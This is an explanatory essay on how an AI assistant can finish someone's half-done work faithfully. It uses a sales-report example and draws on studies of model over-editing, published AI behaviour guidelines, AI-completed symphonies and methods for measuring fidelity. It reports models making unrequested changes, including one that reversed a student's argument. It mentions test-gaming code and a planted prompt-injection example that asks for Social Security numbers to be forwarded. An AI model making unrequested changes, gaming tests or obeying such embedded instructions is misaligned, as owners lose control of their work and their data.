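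They compared the versions using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. If the models had been responding to what each essay needed, we would expect their changes to vary more from one essay to the next.

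The meaning shifted most when the researchers asked the models to complete or expand an essay. One student's essay on self-driving cars opened with a friend's birthday and a car crash on an icy road, considered both sides, and concluded that the student wouldn't buy one because they enjoyed driving and thought people should be responsible for it. In GPT-5 mini's completion, the writer now supports regulated deployment and won't buy a self-driving car until the technology is demonstrably reliable. The completion also adds passages on cybersecurity, legal liability and fair access.

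This is weaker evidence about finishing other people's work than it sounds, because the test was strange. The models were told that the text was "only the first paragraph" and that they should finish the rest, but they had the whole essay. Its argument was already finished, so they could hardly write more without adding to it.

The instruction that the researchers call "minimal" has a similar problem. They told the models to "rewrite this essay" and keep to a similar length, so the large changes that followed, including a 31% to 56% drop in pronoun use, don't show that models ignore requests for small edits.

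The grammar instruction was a fairer test and usually led to much smaller changes, but it could still alter an argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America wasn't ready. This revision dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed from it. The expert's comments may explain some changes of this kind, because the comments often dealt with content. When GPT-5 mini revised for grammar without seeing them, the average shift in meaning was about a third as large as when it saw them.

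Nobody asked the students what they thought of the AI versions. Their own revisions are good evidence of what they would have done, but people also leave things unrevised because they are tired or don't know how to fix them. Some of the students might have preferred the AI's essay, though they would be less likely to welcome one that reversed their argument.

### Being satisfied with the result

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They chose 45 at random to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it for less than 40% of their text or not at all. Their essays, and their opinions of those essays, were much like those of the people who wrote alone. The rest relied on it heavily and said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied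 as the people who wrote alone.

The share of essays that took no side was also 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone, according to another AI model that judged the essays. Using the model may have led people to drop an opinion, or people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers assigned access to the model at random but the participants chose how much to use it.

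In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite arrangement, in which an AI writes the draft and a person finishes it. They asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. The participants wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they supplied the details, a model wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

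Software that compares writing styles showed that editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style. But the edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to anything the participants had written alone. Different people's edited texts also resembled one another more than their unaided ones did. Yet the participants rated the edited texts as just as true to their own style as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

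The software may have detected features that people don't think of as part of their style. The participants also wrote different kinds of text with and without the AI, which makes the comparison less exact. But if they missed traces of the AI's style, they missed them while editing to remove them. Someone who checks a finished report for wrong figures is even less likely to notice that its tone has changed.

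The heavy users in the first experiment noticed that they had lost their voice, while the people editing drafts didn't think they had lost theirs. The second group had chosen the details and reworked the sentences themselves, which may have made the text feel like their own. Both groups were content with writing that differed measurably from what they would have written alone. An owner's approval therefore shows that they accept the result, but it is much weaker evidence that the result is what they set out to write.

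### What this means for Mara's report

Most of these tasks called for small changes, so their results aren't evidence that an owner is wrong to ask for a better draft. The programming studies count almost everything beyond the smallest repair as excess because the task was a repair. A programmer who had asked for a sturdier function might have welcomed GPT-5.4's 60 lines. If Mara asks for a more useful report, the assistant has to change more than the minimum.

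The results do count against making improvements nobody requested. When the models made large changes to code, they added the same sort of checks to many different functions. They also pushed essays with different arguments in the same direction. A change can only serve Mara's aim if it depends on what she is trying to do. If an assistant would make the same change to anyone's sales report, making it to hers is no evidence that she needs it.

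The smallest correct change to North and South is usually none, so Mara can directly measure how much the assistant changed unnecessarily. East and West don't exist yet, so she has no smallest correct version to compare the assistant's work with. None of these studies tested an assistant on producing the missing parts of a draft that was really half finished.

Asking the assistant to keep North and South as they are will probably help, and nothing in the studies suggests that it would make the new sections worse. But Mara shouldn't rely on the request alone, since models told to make minimal edits still made many unnecessary ones. Before handing the report back, the assistant can compare the two old sections with her original line by line and undo any change it couldn't justify to her.

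## Who may decide on a change, and when to ask

An assistant might be able to justify a change to Mara and still need her agreement before making it. If it is sure that ranking the stores by sales would help the director, it has a good reason to tell Mara so. But it may make the change only if she has authorised it, and a request to finish a report leaves most of what she authorises unstated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document about how their models should behave, and all three documents address some version of this problem.

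### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Anthropic wants its Claude models to consider when somebody gives them a task.

| Consideration | Anthropic's example | In Mara's report |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires: what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed | Fill in East and West, and leave North and South alone |
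| Final goals: the motives behind the request | Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them | Tell her that she swapped two digits in North |
| Background desiderata: standards the person may never think to mention | Keep to the programming language already in use | Keep the plain tables |
| Autonomy: the person's right to decide matters within their own purview | If the model disagrees with how someone wants a bug fixed, it can object but should try to do it their way | Argue for the ranking, then list the stores by name if she still wants that |
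| Wellbeing: the person's long-term interests | If someone's boss will fire them unless the code works, the model might consider whether to address the stress | Probably nothing, unless she says her job depends on it |

The example about bugs is the most useful one for a finisher because it separates noticing a fault from correcting it. Mara's swapped digits are clearly a mistake and quick to correct. But correcting them changes the total for North, and if she has already quoted that total in an email, the report and the email will no longer match. She needs to know about the error either way. The phrase "not necessarily" leaves some room for the assistant to fix the error too, provided it tells her.

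Background desiderata favour reproduction, final goals favour improvement, and autonomy favours leaving the decision to Mara. Askell and colleagues want the model to balance these considerations and deliberately don't say how much each should count. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, though they accept that judgment is harder to predict and check.

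In one case they do put the aim above the literal request. If a user asks the model to edit some code "so the tests don't fail" and the model can't find a proper solution, it should say so rather than write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, because the user probably wants a working program. By the same reasoning, Mara's assistant shouldn't adjust a store's figure to make a total add up, even if she asked only for totals that pass the spreadsheet's checks.

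The constitution gives less help with the returned goods. It tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. It doesn't say whether a probability of 0.80 that Mara wants gross sales leaves genuine ambiguity. It also warns against using caution as an excuse, since failing to help usually has drawbacks. An assistant could cite the constitution to justify either asking her or going ahead.

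### OpenAI's agreed scope

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets a firmer rule. When an assistant works on its own, it and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and check. The assistant must keep to that scope even if going beyond it seems best for the user. If a wider scope would make the result much better, the assistant should tell the user and seek approval.

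For Mara's report, this means the assistant can't act on two of the three kinds of approval that finishers claim. It may think that Mara would want a column for returns if she knew about West, or that she ought to want ranked tables, but it has to ask her before making either change.

The rule is clear once the scope is clear, as it already is in OpenAI's examples. In one, a user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, so the assistant edits the file and reports what it did. In another, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, hotel, transfers and a $4,000 spending limit, and asks whether they are right.

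Mara did neither of these things. She typed a note, handed over a file and asked for it to be finished. Someone who thinks a report needs a conclusion will count a comparison of the four regions as part of finishing it, but someone who goes by the number of headings won't. OpenAI's rule doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it specifies what the assistant should do once it has an answer.

When a request is unclear, OpenAI also advises the assistant to make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions "as appropriate". When the assistant takes actions rather than just answering, it should limit the expected harm from anything that nobody can undo. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant proposes archiving them instead so that the user can recover any it misjudged. The equivalent for Mara's assistant is to work in a copy of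 her file.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and the constitution. Models from both companies, among others, did the over-editing described in the last section, so Mara can't assume her assistant will behave as its developer intends.

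### Microsoft's draft

Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that autonomous work under the draft has an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it needs renewed authorisation to continue or restart. The model must also disclose operations with lasting effects before it runs them, and it should fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code.

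Suppose Mara and the assistant agree that the job ends when East and West are complete. Under Microsoft's rule, the assistant couldn't tidy North and South afterward. The rule helps prevent an assistant from working on a report indefinitely, but it works only if someone has said when the job is done.

The draft says less about other kinds of drafts. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document about keeping humans in meaningful control of superintelligence. Hennis points out that it doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and that Microsoft isn't yet using it in training. A revised version, due towards the end of 2026, will guide the models Microsoft develops from 2027.

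Microsoft and OpenAI lean more towards restraint, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. They differ less over Mara's report, where an assistant following either Anthropic's examples or OpenAI's rule would fill in East and West, leave the finished tables as they are, and tell her about anything that looked wrong. Neither company says whether the assistant should subtract the returns.

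### Other people who might have a say

Mara owns the report, but she may not be the only one with authority over the assistant. Her employer might have built a reporting tool on an AI model and instructed the assistant to use net sales in every report. Anthropic and Microsoft call a company in this position the operator, and OpenAI calls it the developer. All three generally put its instructions above the user's.

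Askell and colleagues compare the operator to an employer whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without being told why. Their example is an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. An instruction to use net sales is at least as easy to understand, so the assistant should calculate East and West that way, even if it is nearly certain that Mara wanted gross sales.

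That would leave her with net sales for two regions and gross sales for the other two. She may not be able to see her employer's instruction, so if the assistant says nothing, she will probably think it made a mistake. It should tell her that the new totals use net sales and that North and South still show gross sales. The instruction to use net sales in reports might also cover the old tables, but she can decide that more easily than the assistant can.

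Suppose the file contains a comment from a colleague, Tom, that reads "Please sort these by sales." Under all three documents, the comment has no authority of its own. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information, while OpenAI and Microsoft give text from files and web pages no authority by default. They do this largely because an attacker can hide commands in such text. OpenAI's example is a list of productivity tips that ends with a request to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger.

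The rule is sensible here even though Tom isn't attacking anyone, because the assistant doesn't know whether he is Mara's manager or somebody she has already overruled. His comment is evidence that at least one reader wants ranked tables, so the assistant should mention it if Mara seems to have missed it.

The rule also applies to Mara's own note. "East and West to do" is text in a file too, and the assistant acts on it because she asked it to finish the report. If the note also said that the old sales records could be deleted afterwards, the assistant should check with her before deleting them, because she may have written that line weeks ago or copied it from another project.

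### When a question is worth asking

Once the assistant knows that a decision falls within its task, it still has to choose between guessing and asking. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*

*p* is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *C* is the effort needed to undo the mistake, and *q* is the effort needed to ask and answer the question. Multiplying *p* by *C* gives the average effort of undoing mistakes when the assistant guesses.

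Suppose that if the assistant treated returns wrongly, Mara would need 60 minutes to notice that the totals were off, find out why, and redo the work. Answering a question would take her five minutes, including the time to remember what she had been doing. Both times are invented, but the probabilities come from the earlier calculation about her tables.

| What the assistant knows | Chance that gross sales is wrong | Minutes to undo | Average cost of guessing | Better course |
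|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara made the same choice twice, independently | 0.03 | 60 | 1.8 minutes | Proceed |
| She may have copied the first table | 0.12 | 60 | 7.2 minutes | Ask |
| She certainly copied it | 0.20 | 60 | 12 minutes | Ask |
| She certainly copied it, and the assistant flags the new totals | 0.20 | 10 | 2 minutes | Proceed and flag |

If a wrong guess would waste an hour and a question takes five minutes, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than about 92% sure. If the assistant clearly flags the guess, so that Mara knows which two totals depend on it and how the assistant calculated them, she can correct them in ten minutes. A question is then worth asking only if the guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

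The flag helps only if she reads it. She may miss it and have to spend the full hour later. At 0.80 confidence, flagging is still better than asking if she would miss fewer than three flags in ten. As noted earlier, she might clear all the shading in a hurry, so an assistant that knows she never reads comments should ask.

A mistake can also do much more harm than wasting an hour of Mara's time. Even at 0.97 confidence, a five-minute question is worthwhile if an error would be worse than losing about 167 minutes, and closing the wrong shop would be far worse than that. If the assistant knows that the director will use these totals to decide which shops to close, it should ask about returns no matter how regular Mara's tables look.

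If Mara is on a plane, asking her means waiting until she lands. The wait may not hold up the report if it isn't due until the following afternoon, since the assistant can finish everything else and have the question ready for her. If she needs to send the report as soon as she lands, the assistant should fill in the totals using her rule and flag them. It could also prepare the net figures in a separate file, so that she can switch to them in a minute or two.

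The rule depends on how accurate the assistant's probability is. An assistant that says it is 97% sure when it is right 80% of the time will skip the questions it most needs to ask. The calculation also assumes that Mara can answer. There was a fair chance that she had never thought about returns, and if so, she may have to ask the director first, which takes longer than five minutes. She may still be glad somebody raised it before the report went out.

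### Changes the arithmetic shouldn't decide

The rule gives a bad result if the assistant applies it to everything. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Mara would like ranked tables, and she could restore the old order in ten minutes. Going ahead would lose her half a minute on average, so under the rule the assistant should re-sort all four regions without asking. OpenAI's rule on scope forbids this.

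OpenAI's rule is the better one here. The 95% is the assistant's estimate of how much Mara would like its own idea. That estimate may be too high, since the models in the last section made much the same changes to very different work. If it is, Mara bears the consequences. She also loses the chance to decide how her report should look, and the ten minutes don't include that loss.

The returned goods are different because the assistant can't write a total for East without deciding whether to subtract them. It has to guess, ask or leave a gap. It can finish East without re-sorting North. A reasonable policy is to use the arithmetic for choices the assistant must make to finish the task, and to leave optional changes as suggestions unless Mara has clearly authorised them.

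This distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Repeating the column headings on a second page is also optional, but it would be silly to ask about it. Almost anyone who asks for a table to be finished has implicitly authorised it, so the assistant doesn't need to weigh whether to ask.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An assistant can apply the rule only if it realises that it is guessing. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with software agents in *Ambig-SWE*. They replaced reports of real software bugs with vaguer versions and let the agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% compared with agents that had the vague report and couldn't ask. But the models had difficulty telling a vague report from a complete one, so they were poor judges of when to ask.

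The simulated user always had the missing details, so this tests what happens when an owner knows the answer but hasn't said it. When the owner hasn't decided, questions work less well and concrete options can work better, as we saw with the simulated users who couldn't yet state their preferences.

If Mara has a rule in mind for the returns, asking her directly should work. For a closing comparison of the regions, the assistant would learn more by showing her two sample sentences, outside the report, than by asking what kind of conclusion she wants.

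### Whether questions hand the work back

Mara might reasonably object that she asked for help so that she wouldn't have to think about the report. If the assistant asks her about every detail, she still has to do the difficult part, now by answering messages.

This objection is right about some questions. To answer "How should I treat returned goods?", she has to reopen the file, remember what she did in North and South, and look up whether the returns are large enough to matter. The assistant has already done all of that, so it could instead ask: "The totals for North and South are gross sales, with no returns subtracted. West took back a quarter of what it sold. Shall I use gross sales there too?" She can answer this in a word, and she or the director would have had to make that decision anyway.

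OpenAI warns that if an assistant's scope is so narrow that it must constantly confirm trivial actions, users could learn to approve everything automatically. Mara would then lose time on each question, and the assistant would learn nothing from her answers. OpenAI therefore tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. That assumption works well for choosing column widths, but poorly for choosing between gross and net sales, where reasonable people want different things.

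Putting the questions in one message also helps. Mara spends most of the five minutes remembering the report, so a second question might take her only another minute. If the assistant has to ask about the store in West that closed, it may as well confirm the returns too. Even at 0.97 confidence, guessing would waste 1.8 minutes on average. A third question, about column widths, still isn't worth a minute of her time.

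Some owners will want no questions. If Mara says, "Use your judgment, I'll check it tonight," she authorises the assistant to choose how to treat returns and the closed store, but not obviously to add new tables for North and South. A short list of the assistant's choices also becomes more important, because she has to know what to check.

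## How fidelity could be measured

If Mara checks those choices tonight, she can say whether the assistant finished the report as she meant to. Companies have announced that their software has finished a dead composer's famous symphony, but nobody can say whether it did so as the composer meant to.

### Two symphonies completed with AI

In early 2019 an orchestra in London played Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony of 1822 with two new movements. This is a different work from the late sketches that Newbould and Berio used. According to Digital Trends' *Huawei’s A.I. has finished Schubert’s Unfinished Symphony, and we’ve heard it*, Huawei engineers gave a model about 90 of Schubert's pieces and later added music by composers who influenced him. They went through 20 versions in six months. The final one generated melodies for the third and fourth movements on a phone, and the composer Lucas Cantor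 turned them into an orchestral score in 30 days.

Huawei claimed in a press release, published by Aiken PR (2019), that the phone finished the symphony "in the style of the original composer". The violinist and academic Goetz Richter disagreed. In *Composers are under no threat from AI*, Richter (2019) heard only a little Schubert and a lot of film music. How much of that came from the phone is unclear, because Cantor chose among its melodies and filled the gaps between them. He told Digital Trends that he used some melodies that were "not appropriate for 1822" because they seemed to fit.

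The project also ignored the best evidence of Schubert's plan. Limelight's *Huawei completes Schubert’s Unfinished Symphony using AI* mentions that he left a nearly complete piano score of the third movement. Earlier finishers had respected it, as Richter points out, but Cantor used the phone to write a new third movement.

The team that completed Beethoven's Tenth Symphony for Deutsche Telekom, first performed in Bonn in October 2021, started from the composer's very few sketches. Ahmed Elgammal, who led the AI work, describes three bars here and four bars there in Science Focus' *How an AI finished Beethoven's last symphony*.

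People had to make decisions before any software could run. In *Beethoven X*, Gotham, Song and colleagues (2022) explain that one page of Beethoven's written plans mixes ideas for the Ninth and the Tenth, and that he three times wrote two alternatives joined by "or". In the scherzo sketch, many notes lack a clear head. The team chose a reading that suited their theory of how the symphony's themes were related, and they admit that someone only transcribing the ink would probably have read one bar differently. Their idea of the plan therefore influenced the evidence they gave the model.

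People kept choosing among the AI's outputs until the end. In Carey's *Beethoven's Unfinished 10th Symphony Brought to Life by Artificial Intelligence*, the composer Walter Werzowa says he listened to hundreds of AI variations every morning and picked the one that grabbed him. The team required the finished score to consist entirely of generated material. But Werzowa could take as little as one bar at a time and ask for more as often as he liked, which gave him enough freedom to build almost anything.

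Before the premiere, Deutsche Telekom's *Artificial intelligence will complete Beethoven's 10th Symphony* promised a "representative version" of the work. Afterwards, people argued about whether the music was a cold imitation. Deutsche Telekom's *Our Ode to Creativity* (2021) replied that this wasn't the point and that the debate about AI mattered more. *Roll Over, Beethoven* reports that Beethoven biographer Jan Swafford found the result uninspired and lacking Beethoven's way of building rhythms to a climax. Swafford was judging the style, but a completion in Beethoven's style might still bear no resemblance to the symphony he was planning, and no one has that symphony to compare it with.

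### Hiding a real ending

Researchers can test fidelity by hiding the ending of a finished work and asking a finisher to write one. They can then list the decisions in the real ending, such as who committed the murder and who marries whom, and count how many the finisher got right. Comparing the two endings word for word would be pointless, since even the author wouldn't write the same sentences twice.

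The count means little without a comparison. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) show how to supply one in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, though they hid survey answers rather than endings. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them a long survey. A model then predicted each person's hidden answers from the interview and the rest of the survey. It got 72.8% right. Choosing the most common answer every time would have got 59.3% right, and the participants themselves repeated only 79.5% of their answers when asked again two weeks later.

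These figures provide a floor and a ceiling, and a scaled score shows how far between them a result lies:

scaled score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The model's scaled score is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 0.67. When the model knew only facts such as a person's age, sex and politics, it got 60.4% right, which scales to 0.05. Dividing by the ceiling alone would give 92% and 76%, and the second result would look quite good even though the model had learned almost nothing about the individual. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) quotes 85% for this line of research and warns that this is a share of people's own consistency, not the share of answers the model got right.

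Park and colleagues also found that the interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what people would do in games played for money. Similarly, an assistant that is good at finishing detective stories may be bad at finishing sales reports.

Hidden endings have three weaknesses. The first is that the model may already know the ending. A model trained on *Great Expectations* can recall how it ends, just as GPT-4o often reproduced a historical bug exactly. Researchers can avoid this by using private work that the model can't have seen and blocking its access to the web.

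*Great Expectations* illustrates a second problem, because Dickens wrote two endings. In the first, Pip and Estella part for good. On the advice of his friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton, he replaced it with one that suggests they stay together. A finisher who predicted the first ending would have matched Dickens's original plan but not the published book.

A finished work that has been cut short may be easier to continue than an abandoned one, perhaps because its author knew where it was going. Cutting it at a random point also misses the places where people get stuck. Version histories help because researchers can take a draft as it stood when the owner stopped work for the night and compare the assistant's completion with what the owner did the next day, although this still excludes work the owner never managed to finish.

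### Whether anyone can hear the join

The Beethoven team tried another kind of test, which Elgammal describes in Smithsonian magazine's *How Artificial Intelligence Completed Beethoven’s Unfinished Tenth Symphony*. At a concert at the Beethoven House in Bonn in November 2019, a pianist played passages that began with Beethoven's sketches and continued with generated music. The team challenged journalists, scholars and Beethoven experts to say where the sketches ended and the generated music began, and they couldn't. When a string quartet played one of the scores a few days later, only people who knew the sketches intimately could tell where Beethoven's part ended.

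Those people may have remembered which notes were Beethoven's, so their success doesn't show that the join was audible. Everyone else's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Elgammal gives no numbers and the passages lasted only a couple of minutes, while the finished movements each ran to more than 20 minutes.

A small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a listener can tell a genuine passage from a generated one 70% of the time. After hearing ten pairs, the listener will get six or fewer right about a third of the time, which looks much like guessing. A proper test needs many more judgments, and the researchers should decide beforehand the smallest difference that would matter.

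Even a large blind test only measures whether a completion passes for the author's work. A skilful imitator could write a convincing Beethoven finale that Beethoven never had in mind. Conversely, Brandon Sanderson often followed Robert Jordan's plan without imitating his prose, so a reader might easily tell their writing apart. Listeners can also be wrong about what sounds like the author, like the conductor who "corrected" Schubert's own notes for being un-Schubertian.

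### Counting common words

Scholars who study disputed authorship often measure style by counting very common words. Writers choose their subjects deliberately, but they seldom think about how often they use "of" or "but". The literary scholar John Burrows proposed the best-known measure, *Delta*, in 2002. For two texts *A* and *B*,

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z<sub>i</sub>(A) − z<sub>i</sub>(B)|

where z<sub>i</sub>(A) = (f<sub>i</sub>(A) − μ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>

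Here *n* is the number of words counted, usually a hundred or more, and f<sub>i</sub>(A) is how often word *i* appears in text *A*. The mean μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub> come from a collection of texts by many writers. The standard deviation measures how much writers typically differ in their use of the word. Each *z* measures how unusual a text is in its use of one word, and Delta is the average difference. A smaller Delta means a closer match.

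The invented example below uses only three words, with frequencies per hundred words of text.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Owner | Completion 1 | Completion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 (z = −1.0) | 6.5 (z = 0.5) | 5.2 (z = −0.8) |
| of | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 (z = −1.0) | 3.5 (z = 1.0) | 2.6 (z = −0.8) |
| but | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 (z = 1.5) | 0.4 (z = −0.5) | 0.7 (z = 1.0) |

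For the first completion, the differences in *z* are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0, so Delta is 5.5/3, or about 1.83. For the second they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and Delta is 0.30. The first completion's use of "but" differs from the owner's by only 0.4 per hundred words, which counts as much as a difference of 1.0 in "of" because writers vary less in how often they use "but".

To interpret a Delta of 0.30, researchers also need to know how much the owner's own texts differ from each other. If two of the owner's essays typically differ by 0.40, the second completion is as close as it needs to be.

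Delta measures manner and almost nothing of plan. Two endings for *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, one in which Jasper hangs and one in which Edwin walks in alive, could have nearly the same proportions of "the", "of" and "but". The few changes that Claude Haiku made to reverse a student's argument would also hardly affect a count of common words. Delta also needs long texts, usually thousands of words, because a word that appears five times on a page could as easily have appeared three times or seven. Mara's report is mostly tables, so there is very little to count.

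### Asking the owner twice

If the owner is alive, they can say whether the completion is what they wanted, but seeing it may change their idea of what they wanted. They should therefore write down answers to questions about their intent before they see the completion, and answer the same questions again afterwards.

People also change their answers even when they haven't seen a completion. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked patients more than once what care they wanted. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their wishes at some point. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed, partly because people who answer more often have more chances to change.

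A patient's health can change between interviews, so owners of sales reports probably change their minds less often than patients do. Researchers would still need to separate ordinary changes of mind from those the completion caused. They could, for example, randomly give each owner a completion that uses either gross or net sales. If both groups' accounts of what they wanted move towards the version they saw, the completions are influencing those accounts.

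That influence isn't always bad. Mara might write "gross sales", read a completion that shows how much West took back, and sensibly change her mind. She is entitled to act on her new answer, though her first is still the better measure of fidelity.

### What several finishers agree on

An owner's answers can't show whether anyone could have worked them out from the draft. Researchers can test this by giving the same draft to several skilled people who work independently. If nine out of ten list East's stores by name, the draft probably settles the order. If they split evenly over the returned goods, the draft probably leaves the question open, and an assistant that matches the owner's answer may just have been lucky.

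The people who completed Mahler's Tenth agreed on five movements but not on how much counterpoint to add. Comparing the rival editors of Mozart's Requiem is less useful for measuring fidelity, since they all knew Süssmayr's completion.

Agreement is only a rough ceiling, because the assistant might notice a clue that all ten people missed. The ten might also agree because they share a habit. For example, ten accountants could all subtract returns because accountants usually do, regardless of what Mara had put in her tables.

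### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

It would be unfair to expect an assistant to know exactly what an owner wants when even people who know each other well can't do this. Doctors often have to ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted, so medical researchers have tested how accurately relatives can answer. In a typical study, a patient who is still able to decide says whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation during a coma, and a relative separately predicts the patient's answer.

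*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or had discussed their wishes beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a review, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Some of the studies it covers did find that an earlier conversation helped.

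One reason for the errors is that people consider other things besides the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that people deciding for a partner can't entirely put their own wishes aside. In another study, cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, 78% of those deciding paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

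Even when relatives correctly predict what a patient would want, knowing the patient may contribute little. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three models on data from 1,811 Swiss adults. All three, including one that used only demographic facts, predicted people's wishes about resuscitation better than their partners did.

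A stroke study, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows that a high score can be misleading. In one scenario, relatives correctly predicted for 96% of 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, and relatives said yes equally often, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. On a scale where chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the relatives' score is only 0.18. Statisticians call this version of the score *kappa*.

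These studies show why a test of an assistant needs a human for comparison, and why both need to do better than a simple rule. They don't measure how often a skilled person would finish Mara's report correctly, because the relatives had no draft to read and mostly answered yes-or-no questions about imagined emergencies.

### A combined test

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that nobody can confirm a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. They recommend comparing prediction methods on people who can still answer. The same approach suits unfinished work, so a test of fidelity should use real drafts whose owners are available.

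Before anyone else works on the draft, the owner sets aside an untouched copy and writes down what the finished work is for. The owner also answers a list of questions about how the draft should continue, marking any they haven't decided. Someone who won't be finishing the work should write the questions, because the owner may overlook choices that seem obvious to them.

Four finishers then work on identical copies. The first is the assistant, and the second is a skilled person with the same information and a similar opportunity to ask questions. The third is a simple procedure that repeats the pattern of the last finished section with new data. The fourth is the assistant again, given the request and the data but not the draft. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that an AI predictor without evidence about a particular patient will still produce plausible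 answers, based at best on what people in general want. If the assistant does equally well without the draft, it has learned nothing about the owner from the draft.

The owner receives the completions in random order without being told who made them. The researchers score four things separately.

| Score | What the completion is compared with | In Mara's report | What copying the pattern would achieve |
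|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The owner's answers from before | Order of stores, returned goods, the store in West that closed | Right wherever she meant to carry on as before |
| Aim | The purpose the owner wrote down | Whether the director can use it to find the shops that are doing badly | Poor if returns matter |
| Manner | The owner's earlier work | Headings, rounding, and whether a colleague can tell which sections are hers | Nearly perfect |
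| Preservation | The locked copy | Every change to North and South | Perfect |

A blind test measures manner, and Delta can help when the work contains enough prose. To check preservation, researchers can compare the files automatically, using excess edit distance if the old sections needed repair, and then ask the owner about each change.

Preservation needs its own score because ordinary tests often don't check for it. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) examined EDIT-Bench, a collection of code-editing tasks. They looked closely at the 39 tasks whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited code, and found that for 59% of these tasks, the tests wouldn't detect changes outside the part the user had asked about.

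Owners need to see the four scores separately, because an average would hide where an assistant failed. Copying the pattern does so well on manner and preservation that it might get the highest average even if the director couldn't use the report. An assistant that re-sorted all four tables might score highest on aim and lowest on preservation. Owners will disagree about which of these results is worse.

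### What the plan score would show

One report is far too little evidence to judge an assistant. Suppose researchers ran the test on 50 reports like Mara's, each with ten decisions the owner had already made. The results below are invented.

| | Right where copying is right (400 decisions) | Right where copying is wrong (100 decisions) | Total | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the pattern | 400 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
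| Skilled person | 394 | 46 | 88% | 0.67 |
| Assistant | 375 | 55 | 86% | 0.50 |
| Owners asked again two weeks later | 380 | 80 | 92% | 1 |

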